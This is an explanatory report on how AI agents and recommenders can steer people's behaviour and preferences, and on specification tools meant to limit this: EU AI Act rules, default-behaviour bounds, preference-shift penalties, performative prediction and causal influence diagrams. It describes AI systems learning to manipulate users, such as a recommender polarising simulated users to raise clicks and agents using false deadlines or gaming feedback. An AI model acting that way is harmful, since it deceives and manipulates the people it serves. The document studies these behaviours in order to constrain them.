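In 2025, Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". According to the Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), he said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. A pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo had begun to accelerate as soon as he was past the front of the car. Waymo's staff chose this driving style, and the published accounts don't suggest that the software discovered it. They also don't measure whether pedestrians now give way more often.

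Ludwick's argument resembles the case for the vehicle that played chicken with pedestrians, and there is evidence that too much caution can also harm people. Hoodline (2026) describes several incidents in which robotaxis stayed stopped because people were standing close to them. In one, vandals spray-painted a car with three women trapped inside. In another, men blocked a car and tried to get the passenger's phone number.

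Some authorities have begun doing roughly what Ng suggested. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) advises residents on how to share the road with cars that have no driver to make eye contact with. By contrast, California eased its enforcement of jaywalking laws in 2023, according to flyingpenguin's *The Waymo Problem*, a blog post hostile to the company. The post also reports that a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and that the police noted the child was outside the crosswalk.

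However, cars still need to be careful even when people behave well. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) describes a robotaxi almost hitting a toddler who was in a crosswalk.

### Making drivers watch the road

Some cars can steer and brake automatically on a motorway but need a driver who is ready to take over. Their safety depends on the assumption that the driver is watching the road. To enforce this, a carmaker can point a camera at the driver's eyes, sound a chime when the driver looks away, and lock drivers who keep looking away out of automated steering for the rest of the journey.

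The lockout steers drivers, but it seems far more acceptable than locking ward doors. It restricts the machine when the driver stops paying attention, so the driver loses a convenience but can still drive. The door locks instead restrict nurses who might step into the lane, so that the robot can carry on. The drivers also chose to use the feature, and their inattention endangers others on the road.

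A lockout can still be badly designed. Suppose a driver is looking away at 2 checks in 100, and the camera system catches 95% of these lapses but wrongly reports one at 3% of the other checks. In 10,000 checks, the system issues 190 correct warnings and 294 false ones, so about three warnings in five go to a driver who was watching the road. A rule that locks people out after a few warnings would then lock out many attentive drivers. Timing also matters, because a driver who has fallen asleep can't take over. The car has to slow down and stop safely before it gives up steering.

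The carmaker should also be careful about what it trains the system to maximise. If the target were the share of automated driving during which drivers' eyes were on the road, the system could raise its score by locking out all but the most attentive drivers. If the carmaker measured attention by hands on the wheel, drivers could pass the check while reading.

An alert is the mildest form of this influence. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treat systems that detect drowsiness and alert drivers to rest as beneficial, provided they comply with safety laws. A lockout needs a stronger justification than an alert because a driver can ignore an alert.

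### What EU law forbids

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation by AI systems, but only when four conditions are met together:

1. Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
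4. The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The European Commission explains that it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, or one that learned to deceive because deception improved its performance. Specifiers are concerned about a similar failure, in which an agent learns for itself that a false deadline gets more customers to say yes. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation, as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

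Article 5(1)(b) separately bans harmful systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is an assistive robot that forces older people into activities and seriously harms their mental health.

Much of the steering in the corridor and the shop would probably still be legal under these rules. The false deadline for the headphones is deceptive, but losing part of a $42 refund is unlikely to count as significant harm. The robot's horn is neither hidden nor deceptive, and the Commission doesn't count temporary discomfort as significant harm. A locked door takes away people's options without impairing their judgment. However, the shop's false deadline could still break EU consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm.

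The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but none had announced any action about a year after it took effect. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

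The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the EU AI Act, took effect in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, while the ban on manipulation still applies. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports that the law also added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent.

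### Testing five criteria

Since most everyday steering is legal, specifiers need their own criteria for what to allow. Consent, truthfulness, what a person loses by refusing, who benefits and reversibility are all plausible, but each fails if used alone.

**Consent.** Consent can make an otherwise unacceptable technique acceptable. The Commission gives the example of a language course that uses subliminal techniques on learners who have freely chosen it and know how it works. Some influence needs no consent, such as a hospital's sign beside a wet floor. Where consent is needed, it has to come before the influence, so the customer's "yes" to $20 can't excuse the false deadline that produced it. People can also consent only for themselves. Annotators who agree to answer by a rule they doubt can't consent on behalf of whoever later uses an agent trained on their answers. Obtaining consent can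 also go wrong in practice. In the annotator study, participants who saw the figures never received the consent form because of an error, though the ethics board later approved the use of their data.

**Truthfulness.** This criterion rules out the false deadline but allows the horn, which accurately warns people that a robot is coming. It also allows some misleading statements. The Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. However, the criterion also rules out some useful deception, such as the fake phishing emails companies send to teach staff to spot real ones. The Commission considers this kind of training unlikely to cause significant harm.

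**Consequences of refusing.** Someone who ignores the wet-floor sign may slip, but the sign doesn't add to that danger, whereas a car that brakes less readily for people outside crosswalks makes it more dangerous to ignore Ng's request. A specifier should therefore count only the bad consequences that the agent or its designers add. What people are entitled to also matters. A person in a crosswalk is entitled to have the car stop, so a car that keeps going takes that from them, even if other drivers do the same. Yet adding a bad consequence doesn't always make influence wrong, as the lockout for inattentive drivers shows.

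**Who benefits.** The Commission observes that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, whereas persuasion tends to benefit both. But almost any steering benefits somebody. The horn, for example, gets medicines to patients sooner. The criterion also invites paternalism. The Commission says a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking may fall outside the ban, because it is unlikely to cause them significant harm. If a specification let an agent deceive people whenever it calculated that they would gain, the agent could justify nearly anything.

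**Reversibility.** The Commission regards lasting harm as more serious than brief, reversible harm, unless the brief harm happens often. One blast of a horn lasts a second, but forty a day may make staff avoid the corridor permanently. Some effects also outlast the influence on any one person. Annotators may soon forget the rule they learned, but the reward function learned from their answers remains until somebody replaces it. The campaign against jaywalking produced laws that California was still loosening a century later. However, the shop's willingness to reverse the refund on request does not change the fact that a lie was told.

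### Combining the criteria

These criteria work better in a fixed order, with the strictest first. The order below is a proposal, not an established test.

1. Reject influence that relies on falsehood, or on people not noticing it, unless they agreed to that technique beforehand.
2. Otherwise, allow it if people can ignore it at no cost added by the agent or its designers.
3. If there is an added cost, allow the influence only if the people who bear the cost agreed to it beforehand, or if it stops them from endangering others. A danger that the agent itself creates does not count. The cost should be the smallest that works.
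4. If the effects could outlast the need for them, require approval from a person who does not gain from the result, and set a date for reviewing it.

| Influence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Light on the corridor floor | Allow | People can ignore it, provided the robot still brakes gently |
| Horn to clear the lane | Reject | Staff have not agreed to it, and the robot creates the danger |
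| False deadline for a refund | Reject | The customer decides on the basis of a lie |
| Training annotators in partial return | Allow, with review | They know the rule and agreed to it, but the learned rewards may be wrong |
| Asking pedestrians to use crosswalks | Allow | The cars must be equally careful around people who don't |
| Driving on past a hesitant person in a crosswalk | Reject | The pedestrian has not agreed to give up the right to cross |
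| Locking out an inattentive driver | Allow | The driver accepted the condition, and it protects others |

These rules would make robotaxis somewhat less efficient, and in a dense crowd they could make them much less so. Ludwick could object that a robotaxi would get stuck in any busy street. But towns already solve this problem for ordinary traffic without requiring drivers to be intimidating. Pedestrians accept waiting at a traffic light because a public authority decided whose turn it is and the cars have to wait too. A city could give robotaxis priority at certain places in the same way. An industry can influence those decisions too, as happened with jaywalking laws, but it is easier for people to see a public rule and campaign to change it than to do the same with a software update.

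## Comparing people's behaviour with what it would have been

The policy-change test estimates how much more or less often A holds under an agent's policy π than under the reference policy π₀. A specification can limit that difference directly:

|P(A | π) − P(A | π₀)| ≤ ε

Suppose that in the busier corridor the designers set the tolerance ε at 0.05 and use waiting as the reference, under which people keep clear on 80 runs in 100. The light on the floor raises P(A) by 0.10, the horn raises it by 0.18 and provoking people lowers it by 0.75. Each change exceeds ε, so the rule forbids all three actions. It stops the robot from falsifying the assumption as well as from steering people into satisfying it, and the designers don't have to anticipate horns or doorways. But it also forbids the robot to tell people where it is going.

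The rule limits how much the robot can change people's behaviour, whatever means it uses. A robot that usually waits could sound its horn on 5 runs in 18, which raises P(A) by exactly 0.05, or use the light on half its runs. With the earlier figures, either would add about two successful deliveries in 100. The robot would therefore have almost no reason to inform people rather than frighten them.

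This default-behaviour bound follows from the definition of steering, not from a published method. The closest published constraint is one that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers for AI systems that can change what their users want. It requires the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, to develop with the same probabilities as if the system had done nothing. This constraint is stricter than the bound because it has no tolerance, but it applies to people's minds rather than their behaviour. A locked ward door may leave a nurse's wants unchanged, so the constraint could miss it, but a bound on behaviour would catch it.

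### Recommenders that assume fixed tastes

Most of the evidence about such rules comes from recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, articles or products to show people. Many of these systems assume that users' tastes stay the same. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses mathematically what happens when such a system serves people whose tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions, the system still learns what people like, even though its assumption is false. But if it seldom recommends anything other than what it already estimates people like, it can polarise them, an effect that nobody planned and that the algorithm doesn't model.

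Their result is theoretical, but they also cite a 2014 study of real film recommendations by Nguyen and others. In that study, the range of recommended films narrowed over time, and the people who followed the recommendations had a positive experience. People's satisfaction with a system is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't changed their tastes.

A system that plans ahead can choose actions for their effect on people, rather than only drifting into changing them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022) repeat the claim in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Suppose someone with varied tastes clicks on the system's best guess half the time, and someone with a single strong interest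 clicks on it nine times in ten. A system that earns a point per click gets 40 more points per hundred recommendations from the second person. If its recommendations can turn the first kind of person into the second, it has an incentive to make them do so. Its record of correct predictions will then improve, just as A's log improved in the corridor.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) named this problem user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first posted in 2021. User tampering means that a recommender manipulates a user's opinions through its recommendations to increase long-term engagement. It is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's hidden opinions and would raise its expected reward by doing so. The system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend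 from the same training if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

The second definition compares two agents, whereas the default-behaviour bound compares two sets of people's behaviour. It would flag the horn in the corridor example, because a robot trained among people who never reacted to noise would have no reason to make any. It would flag the light for the same reason, so it doesn't distinguish informing people from pressuring them either.

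To see whether an algorithm would find the exploit, they built a simulation with five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever the system recommended an article from the opposing side, the user became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

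The algorithm learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on these. This made them keener on left-wing articles, which it showed them for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on new users with different starting opinions. It did not try to shift the centrist user's opinions, since no recommendations would have made that user click more.

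Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, in a simplified form based on studies of social media users. The experiment therefore can't show how strongly real people would react. But the algorithm learned to use the effect every time they retrained it, without being instructed to. The gain was small, since a crude policy that recommended at random for ten rounds, then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. They had chosen a simple learning algorithm that provably converges on the best policy, so even a slight advantage was enough for it to learn to use the effect. The larger systems that companies use have no such proof and might settle on a different policy.

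This system would violate the default-behaviour bound if the designers applied it to clicks, since a rise from 40% towards 75% is far outside a tolerance of 0.05. They would first have to know what the same user would have clicked on otherwise.

### Estimating and penalising shifts in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it. They train a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences from their history, and a separate formula, which the designers must supply, converts preferences into choices. To predict the effect of a new recommender, they let it make recommendations to simulated users, add each simulated choice to the history, and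 repeat.

They don't try to define a bad change in preferences. Instead they list "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust, and measure how far a recommender departs from them. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is how the user would have changed if the recommendations had been random. The distance is

D = the sum, over all steps, of (value of the chosen item to the user as they are now − its value to the user as they would have been)

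If D is large, the system is satisfying preferences that it largely created. The recommender's training reward gives equal weight to current engagement and to the value of the same items under each of the two safe shifts.

They tested the method on simulated users, who chose less randomly when they had certain tastes. A recommender could therefore raise engagement by moving users towards those tastes, as Russell feared. The table shows average total scores for recommenders that considered only the next step and for ones that planned ahead.

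| Value of the items to | Next step only | Planning ahead | Next step only, penalised | Planning ahead, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user as they have become | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user as they were at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The user after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as reported | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty earned the most engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by its users' earlier preferences. Adding the penalty made the choices valuable by those preferences but reduced engagement by about 30%. The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting that gives a recommender an incentive to manipulate people, so the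 figures can't show how common the problem is.

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues found that judging a system by people's natural preferences, the ones they would have had without it, can still encourage bad influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it and would be miserable if he did. Without the system, he would go on wanting to be a poet, so a system judged by that wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now hates it. The stricter constraint, which requires his state of mind to develop as it would have without the system, prevents this. But in most of the paper's examples, a system under that constraint could do no better than do nothing.

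### Learning about people and steering them

Recommenders are one case of performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes.

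The influence can help people or harm them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. A bound on the change in outcomes would treat these two models alike.

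Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest risk, meaning average error, on data from a fixed population. In performative prediction, the population depends on the model. If θ stands for the model and D(θ) for the data people produce once somebody deploys it, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this into two parts, where φ is the model already in use:

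PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part measures how poorly the new model describes people as they behave now, and designers reduce it by learning. The part in square brackets measures how much harder people become to predict once the new model is running (it is negative if they become easier to predict). Designers, or an algorithm, can reduce it by steering.

In the corridor example, suppose the robot forecasts the chance that somebody will step into the lane, and risk is measured by the forecast's average squared error. While the robot waits, people step in on 20% of runs. The best fixed forecast is then 0.20, with an error of 0.20 × 0.8² + 0.80 × 0.2² = 0.160. A new model forecasts 0.02, so the robot drives ahead with its horn sounding, and people step in on only 2% of runs.

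| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New forecast, old behaviour | 0.20 × 0.98² + 0.80 × 0.02² | 0.192 |
| New forecast, new behaviour | 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² | 0.020 |
| Change due to steering | 0.020 − 0.192 | −0.172 |

All of the improvement from 0.160 to 0.020 came from the horn. The new forecast describes people left to themselves worse than the old one did, so the eightfold difference does not show that the robot became better at predicting people.

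Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that performative prediction is broader than Goodhart's law, because it can happen without anyone trying to manipulate anything. For example, drivers who follow a navigation app onto a quiet road make that road busy.

### Perfectly calibrated and still poor

Designers might try to rule out steering by requiring calibrated forecasts, meaning that events forecast as 30% likely happen 30% of the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however people respond to them, even if their response jumps at some threshold. He also proved that such forecasts can be as bad as possible in another respect.

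In his example, an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is above 50%. A forecaster that picks at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, and no test that treats nearly identical forecasts alike can detect a meaningful fault in it. But its squared error is 0.25, the same as for forecasting 50% on a coin toss. If it forecast 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and the squared error would be only 0.01. Forecasting 100% would give the same error.

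The calibrated forecaster is stuck at a poor equilibrium because the data it produces contain no evidence that another forecast would do better. But a forecaster rewarded for low error would gain by pushing people to one extreme or the other. A specifier therefore can't rely on either calibration or low error as a safeguard. Perdomo adds that someone looking at the calibrated forecaster's record might believe it wasn't influencing people at all.

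### How far an agent could move people

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe a measure of how far a company could steer its users, called performative power:

P = the largest value, over all actions open to the company, of the average expected change in each person's data

They illustrate it with a website that depends on Google for visitors. In online experiments, moving a top search result down could divert up to 66% of its clicks. Suppose that 80% of the referrals to the site come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and that the effect is a fifth weaker in second place. Applying the weaker figure throughout, Google could influence at least

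0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the traffic. The shares are hypothetical, but an investigator could replace them with measured ones. Any single action gives a lower limit on power, since a company might have stronger actions that nobody has tried.

The gain from steering people can't exceed a fixed multiple of a company's performative power, so a company with no such power can improve its predictions only by learning. In one simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two competing companies with interchangeable services have none. By that standard, the hospital robot is a monopoly, because a nurse can't take her patients to another corridor.

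If the data record only whether somebody steps into the lane, the robot's power is at least 0.18 because it can sound its horn, and at least 0.75 because it can provoke people. Since power measures everything the robot could do, and not just what it does, designers who can show that an agent's power over an assumption is below their tolerance don't need the default-behaviour bound, which limits what the agent does.

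### Choosing the reference

Everything in the bound depends on π₀. Research on preventing side effects, the needless changes an agent makes to its surroundings, has tested several kinds of reference. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three of them, and each has a counterpart in the corridor.

The first is how things were when the agent started. If a new clinic opens next door and more people cross the lane, P(A) falls even though the robot did nothing to cause it. A robot required to keep P(A) at its launch-day value would then have to steer people to restore it. This is called interference in the side-effects literature.

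Another reference is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. This accounts for the clinic, but it can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects to get back to the reference. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt because that is where it would have been. The corridor robot could similarly frighten people in the morning and lure them into the lane in the afternoon, so that the day's average matches the reference.

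The stepwise version compares people's behaviour with what it would be if the agent did nothing from this moment on. This removes the agent's reason to offset, but it also leaves out the effects of everything the agent has already done. If staff have learned over several months to avoid the corridor, they will keep avoiding it even if the robot stops acting, and the comparison will show almost no difference. For steering, inaction since launch is the best of the three baselines, although it is the hardest to observe.

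Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues note that a car on a motorway would probably crash if its software stopped acting. The car's designers need a reference that is itself safe, so they have to decide what counts as normal driving. The choice of reference can determine in advance which actions pass. If the hospital used the horn as its reference, the horn would pass, while the light (−0.08) and waiting quietly (−0.18) would both break the rule.

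Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a recommender's effect on someone's preferences with how those preferences would develop if that person could see and absorb everything available. Nobody can collect such data, so they used random recommendations as an approximation. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. Random recommendations also influence people. In the simulation, they shifted users' tastes in the opposite direction from the other recommenders.

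The hospital can come closer to the ideal, because a light on the floor tells people nearly everything they need to know. The designers could require P(A) to stay between the figures for uninformed and informed people, give or take the tolerance, which gives a range of 0.75 to 0.95. A robot that waits or uses the light would pass, and one that always sounds its horn would still fail. However, widening the range to allow for information also leaves room for threats, because a robot could sound its horn on five runs in six and stay within the limit.

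### Measuring behaviour that nobody sees

Once the robot has stopped waiting, nobody can see how people would have treated a waiting robot, so the hospital has to keep repeating the policy-change test. Checking a tight tolerance takes far more data than detecting a large effect. After 100 runs under each policy, with P(A) near 0.80, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points, more than twice the tolerance of 0.05. Finding no significant difference doesn't by itself show that the robot complies. To have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless policy stays within the tolerance, at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 1,100 runs under each policy.

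Companies that can't run such experiments may try to estimate the missing behaviour from records. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, this can work if the company recorded its predictions and randomised them suitably, but there is no general guarantee if the predictions varied smoothly and involved no randomness. In that case, a given prediction always went to the same kind of user, so nobody can separate its effect from the effect of who those users were.

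The 2022 recommender study shows how such estimates can mislead. When Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalised recommender on their learned model of users, the model estimated its summed score at 7.17, but the true score in the simulation was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so it was good enough for choosing between the two, but it would have been a poor basis for certifying that either stayed within a tolerance.

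### Steered individuals and people who adapt

An average can stay the same while individuals' behaviour changes. Suppose the horn drives staff out of the lane but attracts curious children into it, and people still step in on 20% of runs. The bound is satisfied exactly. But those could be the same runs as before or completely different ones, so the share of runs on which the horn changed whether somebody stepped in could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

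Performative power avoids part of this problem because it measures the size of each person's change before averaging, so opposite changes add up instead of cancelling. But it is still an average. If the horn terrifies one person in twenty and has no effect on anyone else, the result is 0.05. An experiment also can't measure an individual's change directly, because nobody meets both robots at the same moment. Designers can apply the bound separately to groups they have reason to worry about, such as children or people who use walking frames, but each group would need its own 1,100 runs per policy.

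People also adapt. The standard theory of performative prediction assumes that they respond to each model as if it were the first they had met, and Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the past also affects their response. In the corridor, the past can affect whether a robot passes. Suppose the hospital measures the reference again after six months of the horn, and nervous staff now keep clear of a waiting robot on 95 runs in 100. The horn's 98 is then only three points above the reference, so it passes. If the hospital instead keeps the old figure of 80, a robot that has only ever waited might fail because staff have got used to it.

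Assigning policies to whole wards, as suggested for the policy-change test, also helps here. One ward's robot has to keep waiting throughout, and the wards should share few staff.

### What people want for themselves

Ashton and Franklin raise an objection that better measurement can't answer. Some people welcome a change in their preferences, and others don't welcome the same change from the same cause. To tell them apart, a designer has to know their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Somebody may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, for example. One of them dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. The default-behaviour bound would forbid a recommender from gradually changing his taste, even though he wants it changed.

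The same applies to the corridor. One nurse may be glad that a light got her into the habit of looking before crossing, while another may resent it, even though the change in P(A) is the same for both. Carroll and colleagues (2024) support this point with a formal argument. They keep the mathematics of an example fixed, change only the story, and find that influence which seemed objectionable can seem desirable. A formula based only on the mathematics must therefore give the same result for both stories.

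They propose allowing influence only if every version of the person, changed or unchanged, considers the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. The floor light might well pass. But the rule is very cautious, as their example of Bob shows. Bob hates conspiracy videos and would rate the first one −100, but it would convert him, and he would rate each later one +100. If a system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive from the third video onwards. The rule still forbids showing him the videos, because the original Bob never wants to see them, even though the converted Bob always does. That is probably right for Bob, but the same kind of disagreement could block a therapist's chatbot that changes how a patient sees their own past.

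Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender tell people how its recommendations may change them and ask for permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. They concede that a system could respond by influencing people's meta-preferences instead. The hospital should therefore ask its staff before the robot's first run, and keep their answers where the robot's results can't affect them. If P(A) later moves outside the tolerance, a reviewer can find out what caused the change and compare it with what the staff said they would accept. Crossing the bound then triggers an investigation, and the robot can keep its light. The 2022 study treats departures from its safe shifts the same way, as reasons to investigate.

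## Limiting what the agent may change, or be rewarded for changing

A bound on how often people keep clear applies equally whether the robot uses the floor light or the horn, so designers may want to restrict the robot's methods instead. They can list what the robot may change and require it to leave everything else alone, an idea from program verification. Or they can let the robot affect people without rewarding it for doing so.

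### Modifies clauses

To prove anything about a program, an engineer needs to know what each part leaves unchanged. *Frame Conditions (Modifies Clauses)*, a page of teaching notes from the LARA laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, gives an example. A program has three variables, x, y and z, and a procedure whose specification requires only that y go up by one. Another part of the program sets x to 2, runs the procedure, and depends on x still being 2 afterwards. The engineer can't prove that it will be, because a procedure that adds one to y and also changes x would meet the specification. Adding "x and z stay the same" would fix this, but someone would have to update that line whenever the program gained a variable. The line "modifies y" instead means that every variable not listed must stay the same, including any added later.

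*The Modifies Clause*, from the manual for Larch/C++ (a specification language for C++ programs), sets out the rules in more detail. A procedure may change the objects listed in its modifies clause but doesn't have to. A procedure with no such clause must not change any existing object. A programmer can also write "modifies everything", which any procedure satisfies.

Applying such a clause to people is this report's own step. For the corridor robot, it might read:

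May modify: the robot's position and speed, its display and floor light, and its medicine compartment

Condition on the display and light: they show the robot's true route, timing and load

If the modifies clause leaves out the ward doors, the lifts and other people's schedules, the robot must leave them as they were. The clause limits which things the robot may change, but not what it may change them to, so a separate condition must require the display to be accurate. Without that condition, the robot could display a notice that it was carrying emergency blood when it was carrying linen.

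The clause works well against locked doors. The hospital can enforce it by giving the robot no access to the door controls, so people in the worst-case game can always step out. The horn isn't on the list either, so the robot can't sound it.

However, the robot can still speed up at anyone who drifts towards the lane. It can trap people as effectively as a lock would by stopping against a door that opens outwards, or provoke them into the lane by stopping beside a busy doorway. All of these actions change only its position and speed, which it has to change for every delivery.

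A modifies clause may also leave new objects unrestricted. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets a procedure create objects and change those objects, whatever its modifies clause lists. Under that convention, the robot could create a booking for a free lift for the next hour. It would not have changed anyone's existing booking, but a nurse who needed the lift would have to wait. A clause for an agent therefore also has to list what the agent may create.

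### Messages and beliefs

The clause works worst for beliefs, because a nurse forms her beliefs about the robot from what she sees and hears, and the robot can't set them directly. If "everything else" includes her beliefs, the robot violates the clause by using the floor light or by driving past her. If it includes only what the robot sets directly, no message can violate the clause. Larch/C++ lets a procedure change only the existing objects on its list and whatever those objects depend on. If her beliefs counted as an object, the designers would have to list them to keep the floor light. Listing them would permit any change to them, so the robot could frighten her as well as inform her. It would also permit changes to whatever her beliefs depend on, such as whether a ward door is open.

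Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) face the same difficulty with language-model agents in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. Each tool in their test environment declares its "footprint", the data it reads and writes. They class sending an email as "destructive", along with deleting data and moving money, because nobody can make the recipients unread it, even though its footprint looks harmless: it only adds a message to a mailbox. The agent must propose any destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it.

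This is a sensible rule for irreversible messages, but the user who confirms a message isn't the person who receives it. A shop manager could approve the false one-minute deadline, and the customer would still be deceived. Training an agent to follow such rules is also unreliable. Kovalenko and Redchych found that small models trained to ask for confirmation did so much less often with unfamiliar tools, so the shop should have separate software check each tool call.

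More general schemes also protect only what is included in their description of the system. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines which states of a whole system comply with a contract, and uses a controller to keep the system compliant between the agent's calls. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sketches a way to certify each action only for the resources it reads and writes, so that certificates for separate actions can be combined. Either could protect a door or a lift booking, but neither can protect a nurse's peace of mind unless somebody finds a way to include it in the description.

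### Causal influence diagrams

If designers can't list every route to people's beliefs, they can still find out whether the agent has a reason to use one. A causal influence diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. For a corridor robot rewarded for G, the arrows are:

driving style → people keep clear (A) → successful delivery (G)

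driving style → successful delivery (G)

The direct arrow in the second line is there because a faster robot copes less well with anyone who steps in.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use such diagrams to define a control incentive. An agent has one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative action d for which

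E[U] ≠ E[U with X replaced by X_d]

Here U is the total reward, and X_d is the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. Everything else stays as it is under the optimal policy. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an *instrumental* control incentive, since the agent affects its reward through X.

In the busier corridor, pressuring is the best of the four policies for G, with a score of 0.980. If the robot drove as it does when pressuring, but people behaved as they do around a waiting robot, it would score 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.892. The two scores differ, so the robot has a control incentive on A. Clearing the lane with the horn raises the score by 0.088 and driving faster lowers it by 0.020, so pressuring scores 0.068 more than waiting.

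An earlier definition also counted things the agent would like but couldn't bring about. Under it, a chess program would have had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could achieve that. Carey and colleagues require the agent to be able to affect X. Whatever the probabilities are, a control incentive on X is therefore possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. Even when there is such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers.

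One example is a social media algorithm that is rewarded for clicks. The posts it selects influence users' opinions, which influence what they click on. Designers can't stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can change the reward. If they reward the algorithm for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions, changing those opinions doesn't increase its reward.

### Scoring the robot as if people had not reacted

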